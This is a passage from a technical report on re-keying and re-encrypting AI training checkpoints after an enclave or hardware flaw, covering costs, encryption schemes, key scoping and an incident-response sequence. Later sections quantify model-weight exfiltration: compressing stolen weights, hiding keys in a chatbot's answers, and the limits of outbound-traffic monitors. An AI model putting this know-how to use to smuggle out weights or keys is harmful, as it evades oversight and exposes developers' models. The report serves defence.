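In Lablup's figures from a cluster in use, reading averaged 150.8 GB/s when training restarted and writing averaged 40.1 GB/s during saves, although the storage was rated for 700 and 250 GB/s respectively. The *PRISM* cluster's storage has a peak speed of 150 GB/s. Benchmark results are higher. According to ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, the Aurora supercomputer wrote at nearly 1 TB/s and read at 600 GB/s using only 128 of its 1,024 storage servers. The fastest result in StorageReview's *MLPerf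 Storage v3.0*, from the storage vendor Everpure in September 2026, was 942 GB/s for writing and 632 GB/s for reading.

| Storage | Read, GB/s | Write, GB/s | Time for 1.2 PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup, measured in use | 151 | 40 | 8 h 19 min |
| *PRISM*, peak | 150 | 150 | 2 h 13 min |
| Lablup, rated maximum | 700 | 250 | 1 h 20 min |
| Aurora, benchmark | 600 | 1,000 | 33 min |
| Everpure, benchmark | 632 | 942 | 32 min |

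The times assume that the storage can read and write at full speed simultaneously, so the slower of the two determines the total. If it has to alternate, Aurora would take 53 minutes and the *PRISM* cluster about four and a half hours. Lablup's measured speeds are probably lower than a bulk job would reach. Lablup sampled every 30 seconds, which can understate the speed of saves that last only tens of seconds. Write requests also spent 93 per cent of their time queueing because most of the cluster's servers sent them at once, and a re-encryption job could spread them out.

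The benchmark speeds are probably too optimistic. Everpure's test system had about 866 TB of usable capacity, so it could not have stored the example's checkpoints. Azure's managed Lustre service, which wrote at 690 GB/s in the same round, had about 4.5 PB.

The encryption itself takes little computing power. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured almost 13.9 GB/s for AES-GCM on one core of a recent Intel Xeon. At that speed, decrypting and re-encrypting 1.2 PB takes 48 core-hours. At a more cautious 5 GB/s, it takes 133 core-hours. Keeping up with storage that reads and writes at 600 GB/s would occupy about 86 cores at the measured speed, fewer than two per server in a 60-server cluster.

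Re-encrypting 100 checkpoints requires as much writing as 100 ordinary saves, plus the same amount of reading. Large clusters fail more often, so they save more often. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) needs 155 checkpoints a day and one of 100,000 needs 967. The extra writing equals about 15 hours of normal saves for the smaller cluster and two and a half hours for the larger one. Lablup's cluster saved every 2.2 hours for most of the run, so 100 saves took more than nine days. Re-encryption is a small addition to the storage load at the largest clusters, where storage has to be fast anyway.

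### Stopping the accelerators

Patching the servers is more expensive, because training usually has to stop. MLCommons explains that the servers exchange results after each step and need every server's results before starting the next, so one missing server stalls the rest.

A planned stop has four parts:

1. The cluster saves a checkpoint. Lablup estimates that this took between 18 and 32 seconds.
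2. The operator updates the firmware, restarts the servers and has them attest again. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the start-up of confidential virtual machines, so the example assumes one hour for this whole step.
3. The servers and GPUs set up new keys for memory and for the links between them.
4. The cluster loads the checkpoint and training data. This took an average of 33 minutes on Lablup's cluster.

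The third part adds almost nothing when the machines restart anyway. NVIDIA says a GPU must be reset, which erases its memory, before it can begin a new secure session with its host. In an early release for the H100, NVIDIA told users to shut down and relaunch their virtual machines to get new keys. NVIDIA's later release notes for the newer B200 still listed key rotation as unsupported when a virtual machine has a single GPU. Changing these keys on their own would thus require reloading the GPU's memory, but a firmware update already includes that reload.

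Encrypted links slow the reload very little. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s between the host and each GPU. If 512 GPUs share a 12 TB checkpoint, each receives 23 GB, which takes a little over two seconds. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports 5.2 seconds to create secure contexts for eight workers. Most of the 33 minutes is therefore spent on storage, training data and software.

The stop lasts about 1.55 hours in total. Its cost is the number of accelerators times their hourly price times the length of the stop. The table assumes $3 per accelerator-hour, and the costs scale in proportion to that price. The right-hand columns give the extra cost if the cluster stays idle until the operator has re-encrypted all 1.2 PB.

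| Accelerators | Patch, attest and reload | Extra wait at 600 GB/s | Extra wait at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | $2,400 | $850 | $5,100 |
| 16,000 | $74,000 | $27,000 | $160,000 |
| 100,000 | $465,000 | $167,000 | $1,000,000 |

Idle accelerators account for most of the cost at every cluster size. The 48 core-hours of encryption would cost about $2.40, assuming five cents per core-hour. The cost of stopping the cluster grows with the number of accelerators, while the amount of data to re-encrypt depends on the model and how many checkpoints the operator keeps.

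The operator can resume training after re-encrypting only the latest checkpoint, which takes two minutes at 100 GB/s, and re-encrypt the rest of the data in the background. The figures in the right-hand columns then fall almost to zero, though the background work takes some storage bandwidth from training.

Patching a few servers at a time would not help much. Lablup's cluster had 60 training servers and three spares. Its operator could patch the spares, swap them in for three others, patch those, and repeat, but each swap would restart the training job. Twenty swaps at 33 minutes each would leave the cluster idle for 11 hours. Stopping everything once would leave it idle for less time unless the update takes more than about ten hours.

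An emergency costs more, because the operator may want to cut off suspect machines without waiting for a save. In 23 runs that ended abnormally, Lablup found that the cluster lost 0.98 hours of work on average. This depends on how often the cluster saves. Lablup uses a standard formula for the interval with the lowest total cost:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

With 18 seconds per save and 56.2 hours between failures, the calculated interval between saves is 45 minutes. The cluster saved about every 134 minutes during most of the run, so a shorter interval would have reduced both its ordinary losses and the work lost in a sudden eviction.

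The restart may also fail on the first attempt. Lablup studied 12 series of automatic restarts after failures, and only a third of them succeeded. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. These restarts followed faults rather than planned updates, but installing new firmware on every server at once can also cause faults. Each additional hour of downtime would cost $300,000 for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

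Even so, one stop adds little time compared with the slowdown from training in enclaves. A.X K2's developers planned for about 70 days on 512 B200 GPUs, and a 1.55-hour stop is less than 0.1 per cent of that time. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight GPUs in confidential mode, almost all of it from encrypted traffic between the GPUs. If the same slowdown applied to the whole cluster, it would add at least a week. They tested only one server, so the slowdown across many servers could differ.

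### Backups, replicas and snapshots

The estimate so far covers one copy of each file. An operator may also have backups, replicas at another site, and snapshots of the file system at earlier times. Each copy may contain the old ciphertext, so the operator has to rewrite or delete all of them.

Snapshots can double the storage that re-encryption needs, because a file system usually keeps the old blocks for a snapshot when a file changes, and re-encryption changes every block. In the example, the old 1.2 PB would remain alongside the new 1.2 PB until the snapshots expired. Lablup's cluster had used 963 TB of about 2,252 TB, so a full rewrite with snapshots in place would have filled 86 per cent of its capacity. If the operator removes the snapshots first and rewrites one checkpoint at a time, re-encryption needs only 12 TB of temporary space.

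Replicas at other sites take longer to re-key. If the operator re-encrypts the files in the cluster and sends them to another site at an assumed 10 GB/s, the transfer takes 33 hours. Backups may also be on slower media. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the Apertus model team put even its working checkpoints on hard disks, which have enough capacity and sequential speed, and kept solid-state storage for small files.

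The operator can make new backups from the re-encrypted files and then delete the old ones without reading them. Each copy adds 1.2 PB of writing, so one replica and one backup bring the total to 3.6 PB. The last old copy may survive for days after the cluster has resumed training. This work doesn't keep accelerators idle, so it costs much less than stopping the cluster, but the operator has to know where every copy is.

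### Updatable encryption

When a cloud provider stores a backup but does not hold its keys, re-encryption normally means downloading all the data, encrypting it again and uploading it. At 10 GB/s, the data in the example would take 33 hours to transfer each way. The owner could instead give the provider the old and new keys, but the provider could then read everything.

Updatable encryption avoids both problems. The owner computes a short token from the old and new keys and sends it to the storage provider. The provider uses the token to convert the ciphertext to the new key and learns nothing about the data.

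A small example shows how this can work. All arithmetic is modulo 17, as in the earlier example of secret sharing. The message is 7, the old key is 5, and the public number for this block of data is 3. The owner encrypts by adding the product of the key and the public number:

7 + 5 × 3 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17

To change the key to 9, the owner sends the token 9 − 5 = 4. The provider multiplies the token by the public number and adds the result to the ciphertext:

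5 + 4 × 3 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17

The owner decrypts with the new key:

0 − 9 × 3 = −27, which is 7 modulo 17

The provider has converted the ciphertext without knowing the message or either key. This toy cipher is not secure, since anyone who knows one message can calculate the key. One scheme by Boneh and colleagues adds small random errors to the products, which makes finding the key a hard problem from lattice cryptography. The errors accumulate with each conversion, so the scheme leaves room for them. A 60-bit block holds only 44 bits of data, which makes files 36 per cent larger.

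Their other scheme adds a new layer of AES encryption at each rotation. It is much faster, but the owner has to set the maximum number of rotations when first encrypting the file, and a reader has to remove every layer. Decryption therefore becomes slower with each rotation, and after about fifty rotations it is slower than the lattice scheme. Boneh and colleagues compared both with ReCrypt, an earlier scheme based on elliptic curves, on a single core of a desktop processor and with messages of 100 KB:

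| Scheme | Re-encryption speed | Time for 1.2 PB |
|---|---|---|
| Nested AES, up to 128 rotations | 3,766 MB/s | 89 core-hours |
| Lattice scheme | 80 MB/s | 4,200 core-hours |
| ReCrypt | 0.14 MB/s | 2.4 million core-hours |

ReCrypt would take one core more than 270 years. The lattice scheme is feasible, since 1,000 cores would finish in a little over four hours. Nested AES takes about as little computation as ordinary encryption. On the same processor, which has a top AES speed of 4.45 GB/s, ordinary decryption and encryption of 1.2 PB would take 150 core-hours, because the data passes through the cipher twice.

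Boneh and colleagues recommend the nested scheme for data that its owner will re-encrypt at most about twenty times. Checkpoints fit this limit because Intel aims for two recoveries a year and few checkpoints remain in use for ten years. Each rotation adds 48 bytes, which is negligible for large chunks.

Updatable encryption would save little time inside a training cluster. The storage still has to read and write every byte, which is the slow part, while ordinary encryption needs fewer than two cores per server. Its main advantage is for copies at another site. The owner downloads a header of about 116 bytes per chunk, 139 MB in all, and sends back tokens instead of downloading and re-uploading 1.2 PB. Re-wrapping needs about as little traffic but keeps the old data keys.

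An attacker who has the old keys and can also watch the storage provider could work out the new keys. In the small example, adding the token, 4, to the old key, 5, gives the new key, 9. The owner also has to trust the provider to delete the old ciphertext.

### How much data one key may encrypt

Operators have to change keys from time to time even if no one has stolen them, because AES-GCM becomes less secure as one key encrypts more data. The US standards agency NIST allows at most 2³² encryptions, about 4.3 billion, under one key if software picks the nonces at random. A nonce has 96 bits, so after that many encryptions the chance that two are the same is

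(2³²)² ÷ (2 × 2⁹⁶) = 2⁻³³

or about one in 8.6 billion. The limit is strict because a single repeat is dangerous. A draft from the IRTF, the research body that works alongside the IETF, warns that reusing a nonce has serious consequences for both the secrecy and the integrity of the data.

Whether a cluster reaches the limit depends on the size of the chunks it encrypts. If one key encrypted all 1.2 PB, 1 GB chunks would need only 1.2 million encryptions, but 4 KB chunks would need 293 billion, 68 times the limit. Chunks of about 280 KB would just stay within it.

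The total volume of data encrypted under each key matters too. According to AWS, NIST's specification suggests a limit of 2⁶⁸ bytes per key, about 295 exabytes. At that point, an attacker has a 50 per cent advantage in telling which of two messages a ciphertext contains. AWS keeps this advantage below 2⁻³² by default. The advantage grows roughly with the square of the amount of data, so AWS's default allows about 2⁵²·⁵ bytes, or 6.4 PB, per key.

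The example's checkpoints fit within this margin, but a busy cluster would soon exceed it. MLCommons calculates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would write over 14 PB of checkpoints a day, so a single key would pass 6.4 PB in less than half a day. Preuß Mattsson also concludes in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that AES-GCM with random nonces provides less than the 128 bits of security people usually expect.

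Envelope encryption avoids these limits for stored files, because each data key encrypts only one chunk. The master key encrypts only the short data keys, and would reach 4.3 billion encryptions after about 3,600 sets of 1.2 million data keys. NIST asked for comments by March 2025 on two ways to relax the limits in the standard. It could adopt a cipher with larger blocks, or endorse a method of deriving a fresh key along with each nonce.

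The limits also apply to the link between a processor and its GPU, which can use one key for a long time. A link running constantly at 10 GB/s would carry 6.4 PB in about a week, although training sends far less data. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* express the threshold for rotating these keys as a maximum attacker advantage, like AWS's margin. In the early H100 release, an application crashed if it ran out of nonces. A long training run therefore needs either an occasional restart or a driver that can rotate the link keys.

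### Designs that make re-keying cheap

Most of these costs depend on choices the operator makes before a flaw is discovered. An operator that has to re-encrypt everything can only speed up the work by buying faster storage, but one that knows which files are affected may have much less to re-encrypt.

**Small chunks.** Runtimes such as DeepSpeed already write each checkpoint as hundreds or thousands of files, each with part of the model or optimizer state, according to *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025). Each file can have its own key, or the operator can divide the files further. Small chunks let many machines share the work, and a job that fails halfway loses little. A program should also check the tag of a whole chunk before it uses any of the data, so a chunk has to fit comfortably in memory. The price is more wrapped keys:

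| Chunk size | Data keys for 1.2 PB | Size of the wrapped keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 1.2 billion | 72 GB |
| 64 MB | 19 million | 1.1 GB |
| 1 GB | 1.2 million | 72 MB |
| 12 GB | 100,000 | 6 MB |

The 1.2 billion wrapped keys take up only 72 GB, which is tiny next to the data, but re-wrapping them would take one core more than three hours, and far longer through a remote key service. Giving each checkpoint an intermediate key avoids this. The master key wraps 100 intermediate keys, and those wrap the data keys, so replacing the master key takes 100 operations at any chunk size. This leaves the intermediate keys unchanged, so the operator also has to replace any that a suspect machine ever held.

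A shard is the part of a checkpoint that one server reads and writes. If each shard has its own keys and each of 60 servers receives only the keys for its own shards, a flaw in one server affects about 20 TB of the 1.2 PB, which takes just over three minutes to re-encrypt at 100 GB/s. The key service has to record which server received which keys, because servers may change places after a failure.

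Giving each server only some of the file keys does not help if every server has the flaw. It also limits only what a server can read from storage. Under some training methods, each GPU temporarily gathers whole layers of the model from the others, so a compromised server may see weights whose file keys it never received.

If every training run has its own master key, the operator has to re-encrypt only the runs whose keys the vulnerable machines held. When a run ends, the operator can remove its key from the cluster, so that a flaw in machines that join later doesn't expose the old checkpoints. If all runs share one key, each new machine adds to the risk for every model the operator has trained there.

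Operators need a checkpoint's optimizer state only to resume training, so they can delete it from older checkpoints kept for testing or comparison. This reduces each one from 12 TB to 2 TB. If 10 of 100 checkpoints stay complete and the other 90 keep only weights, the total falls from 1.2 PB to 300 TB, and re-encryption at 100 GB/s takes 50 minutes instead of 3 hours 20 minutes. Every replica and backup shrinks by the same proportion.

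An operator that keeps only the latest 100 checkpoints may not have to re-encrypt them. After the rotation, each save adds a checkpoint under the new key and deletes one under the old key, so the old ones are gone after 100 saves. At MLCommons's estimated rates, this takes about two and a half hours with 100,000 accelerators and 15 hours with 16,000. At the rate Lablup's cluster saves checkpoints, it would take more than nine days, during which the old files would remain readable with the old key. That is probably too long after a suspected theft, so a smaller cluster should re-encrypt its files.

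## A training cluster: what re-keying achieves once a key may have leaked

To read a checkpoint, an attacker needs both the encrypted file and a key that decrypts it. After a hardware flaw, what the operator can still protect depends on which of these the attacker already has.

| What the attacker has | Eviction | Re-wrapping | Re-encryption | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key but no files | Ends the machine's access to storage | Useless if the attacker has data keys | Works once the old files are out of reach | Removing the old files completes the protection |
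| Files but no key | Stops a suspect machine from getting a key later | Helps a little | Lets the operator do without the old keys | Removing every old key makes the stolen files unreadable |
| Both | Protects only later checkpoints | No effect | No effect on the stolen files | No effect |
| The means to forge a quote, not yet used | No false member to remove | Unnecessary | Unnecessary, and risky while the forger can still join | Unnecessary |

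### A key without the files

Suppose an attacker reads data keys out of one server's enclave but cannot copy any files, because the cluster limits outbound traffic. Evicting the server ends its access to storage, but the attacker can still use the keys to decrypt any copy of the files they get another way.

Re-wrapping does not help here, because it leaves the data keys unchanged and the attacker took those from the server's memory. It would stop only an attacker who took the master key but never saw the wrapped keys.

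Re-encryption protects the data only if attackers cannot reach the old ciphertext. If the operator re-encrypts everything in June but forgets a backup from March, an attacker who has the March keys and gets into the backup in July can still read it. Deleting the old copies prevents this, and re-encryption lets the operator do so without losing the data.

The operator also has to include checkpoints saved after the theft. *The Power of Bamboo* (2024), a paper on searchable encrypted databases, warns that a key update may fail to protect data written between the compromise and the update. In a cluster, an attacker who stays on a server can collect the keys for each new checkpoint until evicted.

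With updatable encryption, an attacker who has the old key and a leaked update token can derive the new key. In some schemes, according to *Interactivity in Constructive Cryptography* (2022), the token can also convert new ciphertext back to encryption under the old key. The operator should therefore keep the tokens away from any machine the attacker may control.

### The files without a key

An attacker who copied a backup or took an old drive has ciphertext that the operator cannot reach. The operator can only ensure that nobody ever supplies the key. Owners use the same principle when they dispose of a drive by cryptographic erase, which destroys the key instead of overwriting the data. NIST (2025) expanded its guidance on this method in September 2025, including how to destroy keys and when owners may rely on keys managed outside the drive.

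Erasing a key works only if no copy survives. In a training cluster, copies may exist in several places:

- next to the files, wrapped under the master key, where the thief probably took them along with the data;
- in the memory of servers that are still running;
- in files that servers sealed to disk, including servers that have left the cluster;
- in backups of the key service.

The thief probably has the wrapped data keys, and could use the old master key to unwrap all of them. Sealed files on retired servers are easy to forget, and a flaw that researchers find years later may let someone open them.

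*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft of NIST's main guidance on keys, recommends keeping an inventory of all keys and recording every access to an unencrypted key. It advises organisations to keep backups of decryption keys for as long as anyone needs the data, but warns that each extra copy makes a leak more likely. Re-encrypting the data under new keys resolves this conflict, because nobody needs the old keys afterwards.

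If the operator only re-wraps the data keys and destroys the old master key, the thief can no longer unwrap the stolen copies. But the same data keys are still in use, so a later leak from any server that holds them would let the thief open the stolen files.

### Both, and how weights differ from a ledger

If the attacker has the files and their keys, nothing the operator does, including re-keying, can affect the stolen copy. The operator can still trace it if the model was watermarked before the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a watermark that hides 128 bits in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where that copy existed. Adding it took 0.1 seconds on one GPU. They recovered the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens, but did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

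Re-keying does more for a blockchain or payment ledger than for a finished model. New private transactions arrive every day, and a new key protects them. A finished model does not change, so re-keying does not protect it once someone has a readable copy.

A model still in training lies between these cases, since each day of training produces new weights. A.X K2's developers planned 70 days on 512 GPUs, which would cost about $2.6 million at the earlier price of $3 per accelerator-hour. If an attacker copies the day-50 checkpoint and the operator rotates the keys that day, the attacker has to pay for the last 20 days of training, about $740,000. If the operator waits until day 69 to rotate them, the attacker can copy that day's checkpoint and has to pay for only one more day, about $37,000.

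The thief also needs the training data and the methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes such methods as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and notes that a short conversation can pass some of them on. Changing storage keys does little to protect them.

A leak of a few ledger entries can harm the people they concern, whereas Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. However, a thief can use an approximate copy of a model, which may be much smaller than the original, but needs exact copies of ledger entries.

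### A forged quote that nobody has used

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can pose as a trustworthy server and request keys from the key service. An attacker who has not yet done this has neither keys nor files, so nothing needs to be re-encrypted. Closing admission is the urgent task, because an attacker who can still join will also receive any new keys.

A private cluster can block a stolen key more easily than a blockchain can, because its operator knows every server and can restrict the key service to a list of machines on an internal network. The list doesn't help if the key was stolen from one of the cluster's own servers. That server then needs a reset and a new entry on the list.

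To confirm that the attacker has not used the forged identity, the operator needs to check the key service's log. Every release of a key should match a known server at its usual network address, at a time when that server was starting or loading a file. If a release is unexplained, the attacker may already have a key.

### How much one server's keys expose

The damage from a break-in on one server depends on which data keys that server receives.

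Suppose 100 checkpoints of 12 TB each come from four runs, 25 from each. An attacker breaks into one of 60 servers, one that has worked only on the latest run.

| What one key covers | Data the attacker can open | Share of all data | Complete model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.2 PB | 100% | Yes, 100 checkpoints |
| One run | 300 TB | 25% | Yes, 25 checkpoints |
| One checkpoint, and the server has only the latest key | 12 TB | 1% | Yes, one checkpoint |
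| One server's shard throughout a run | 5 TB | 0.4% | No, a sixtieth of 25 checkpoints |
| One shard of one checkpoint, and the server has only the latest key | 200 GB | 0.02% | No, a sixtieth of one checkpoint |

In the third row, only 1 per cent of the data is at risk, but that includes the whole of the newest model. Splitting keys by time reduces the number of checkpoints that leak, but whether the attacker gets a working model depends on how the keys are split by shard.

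The last row requires servers to forget old keys. A server can do this by creating a data key for each file, wrapping it under a public key, and erasing the data key after saving the file. The server then needs the key service to read the file again, for example after a crash. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) describes a storage design that wraps data keys under a public key.

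The figure of one sixtieth applies if the servers together hold one copy of the model. If the cluster trains four copies in parallel on 15 servers each, every server holds a fifteenth of the model, and 15 servers with different parts are enough to recover all of it.

It also assumes that each server always gets the same shard. Suppose instead that the scheduler assigns shards at random after each restart. After r restarts, the expected share of the model for which a server has received keys at some point is

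1 − (59/60)ʳ

After 23 restarts, this is about 32 per cent. The pieces would come from different stages of training, but the resulting mismatch may not stop the thief. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that keeps rewriting a model's weights in equivalent forms so that pieces stolen at different times do not match, and showed that an attacker can reverse much of the rewriting with a standard matrix calculation. They then fitted one recovered layer into a smaller model with only tens of training steps, although relearning a whole model from such layers was much harder. The scheduler should therefore return each server to its old shard where possible.

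Narrow key scopes help most against an attacker who has to attach a probe to each machine, and less against one who controls the whole cluster's software.

### How long a theft takes, and what the logs can show

The released weights of the example model take up 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Moving them over a link of 1 Gbit/s takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

An attacker who can read the weights may shorten this by compressing them. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter and repaired it with further training on a billion tokens. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed by the same method to 1.5 bits per parameter fell from 70.5 to 48.5, but they had repaired it with only 50 million tokens. They also found that larger models seem easier to compress,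 judging by the error in the weights. A thief of a trillion-parameter model might therefore need to copy about one bit per parameter, or 125 GB.

| Outbound speed | Full checkpoint, 12 TB | Weights, 2 TB | Compressed weights, 125 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 2 h 40 min | 27 min | 100 s |
| 1 Gbit/s | 27 h | 4.4 h | 17 min |
| 100 Mbit/s | 11 days | 44 h | 2.8 h |
| 1 Mbit/s | 3 years | 185 days | 12 days |

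Encrypted files do not compress, so a thief without the key has to move them at full size. An attacker inside an enclave can compress the weights first, although Brown and colleagues note that the defender might notice the computation.

An attacker can send out a 32-byte key in less than a millisecond at any of these speeds, or hide it in a model's ordinary answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a method for detecting hidden data in an inference server's responses. Some attacks that hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a key would take about 8,500 tokens, or 28 answers of 300 tokens, while the 125 GB of compressed weights would take 33 trillion. Limits on outbound traffic can therefore stop the weights from leaking, but they cannot show that no key has leaked.

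Operators still need to respond promptly even when a link is limited to 1 Mbit/s. In the 85 days between Intel's disclosure of ÆPIC Leak and Secret Network's ejection of vulnerable nodes, such a link could have carried 918 GB. That is less than half of the uncompressed weights, but enough for seven compressed copies.

Brown and colleagues also model a theft through a public chatbot, which has to send data out all day. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, hides data in a tenth of the text they receive and runs a 0.1 per cent risk of detection each day. By the paper's formula, stealing a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take 6,000 days, or 188 days if compression made the weights 32 times smaller. Compression raises the chance of finishing undetected from 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. A training cluster serves no public users, so its operator can set much tighter limits on outgoing data.

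The traffic log helps the operator judge whether an attacker who may have a key also has the model files. If the cluster sent out only 20 GB of unexplained data while the flaw was exploitable, the attacker probably has no complete model, even a compressed one, and the operator should assume that a key may have leaked without the files. If 3 TB left without explanation, the operator has to consider that the attacker may have both.

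The log is useful for this only if it goes back far enough. A flaw usually exists for years before disclosure, so a log of the last 30 days misses most of the period when the key could have leaked. The records must come from network equipment that a compromised server cannot alter. They do not show whether someone has physically removed a drive, so the operator also needs a drive inventory.

### Whether to re-encrypt everything after each disclosure

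*The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) contrasts active revocation, in which the owner immediately re-encrypts stored files, with lazy revocation, in which each file stays under the old key until someone next changes it. Lazy revocation suits documents that people edit, but nobody edits a checkpoint after saving it, so a checkpoint would stay under the old key until the operator deleted it.

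The main reason to re-encrypt everything is that key theft leaves little trace and re-encryption is cheap. If a cluster of 512 accelerators stood idle while it re-encrypted 1.2 PB at 100 GB/s, the delay would cost about $5,100, or 0.2 per cent of the $2.6 million that a 70-day run costs. Re-encryption would therefore be worth its cost if there were more than a 0.2 per cent chance that an attacker had a key but not the files, and would later get them. Re-encrypting in the background lowers that threshold. Regular practice also reveals faults in the procedure before an emergency, as a rehearsal might have done for Secret Network in 2023.

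Operators also have good reasons not to re-encrypt after every disclosure. Many flaws cannot reveal a key. The recent one in Intel's verification library, for instance, requires new verifier software but not new storage keys. Re-encryption can also make a leak worse, because a single machine that re-encrypts every file has to receive every data key. If that machine is vulnerable, a leak of one shard may become a leak of every model. A faulty job could also destroy the only good copy of a checkpoint if the old copy is deleted promptly.

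If the flaw could have exposed enclave memory, the operator should re-encrypt every file whose key a vulnerable server held, without waiting for evidence of an attack. The log of key releases shows which files those are. If the log is incomplete, the operator has to re-encrypt every file. Each patched server should process only its own shards.

### What guidance on weight security says about keys

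Guidance on protecting model weights focuses on preventing their theft. RAND's 2024 report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defined five security levels for AI developers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by one co-author's company, Irregular, lists 38 distinct attack methods.

A task force of security engineers has since begun to turn the highest level, meant to withstand the most capable state agencies, into a detailed standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a network with no external connections that contains "Weight Enclaves", which are guarded subnetworks rather than TEE enclaves. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, making it infeasible to steal a model. The proposal does not specify the limit, which works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary.

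Their rules require accelerators to store keys in dedicated hardware that the host cannot read, and two people to approve operations on the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. They do not require rotating keys or re-encrypting weights after a compromise. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare. It builds on a NIST catalogue of security controls, in which *SC-12 Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management* asks organisations to define their own requirements for generating, distributing, storing and destroying keys.

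Their design also requires transfers above the traffic cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Each drive contains ciphertext under the key in use when it was written, so a re-keying plan has to include these copies.

Anthropic limits outbound traffic, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The paper also recommends revoking access quickly and requiring every message that leaves an inference server to be a response to an incoming request.

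Barker and Barker give the most specific instructions for a compromised key. Its owner must stop encrypting with it and revoke it, but may still use it to decrypt existing data if the organisation accepts the risk. They call for a damage assessment and a written recovery plan, and warn that recovery is complex and expensive when many parties share the key. Their sections on compromise do not specifically require owners to re-encrypt stored data, so a training operator must decide whether to do so.

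### An order of action

1. **Close admission and cut outbound traffic.** This takes minutes, is easy to reverse and stops an attacker with a key from getting the files. One person should be able to order it, even if releasing or destroying keys needs two.
2. **Copy the logs to a separate system.** The operator needs the records of key releases and traffic to judge what has leaked, and the next steps may overwrite them.
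3. **Save a checkpoint, then evict and patch the servers.** Saving takes less than a minute. The operator should skip it if an attacker may be active on a server, and accept the loss of about an hour's work. Servers whose attestation keys may have leaked also need a reset.
4. **Create new master and data keys on a patched machine.** They must not depend on the old keys in any way. Barker and Barker warn that emergency keys distributed in advance may have leaked at the same time as the ones in use.
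5. **Re-encrypt the latest checkpoint and resume training.** This takes two minutes at 100 GB/s, and every later checkpoint will be under the new keys.
6. **Delete what nobody needs, then re-encrypt the rest.** Old optimizer state makes up most of the data. Finished models and recent checkpoints should come first, because they are worth most to a thief.
7. **Test the new copies, then delete the old files and finally the old keys.** Deleting the files protects against an attacker who has a key, and deleting the keys protects against one who has files. The operator can seldom rule out either, so both have to go, including backups, transported drives and sealed copies. The keys go last because the old files are the only fallback if a new copy turns out to be damaged.
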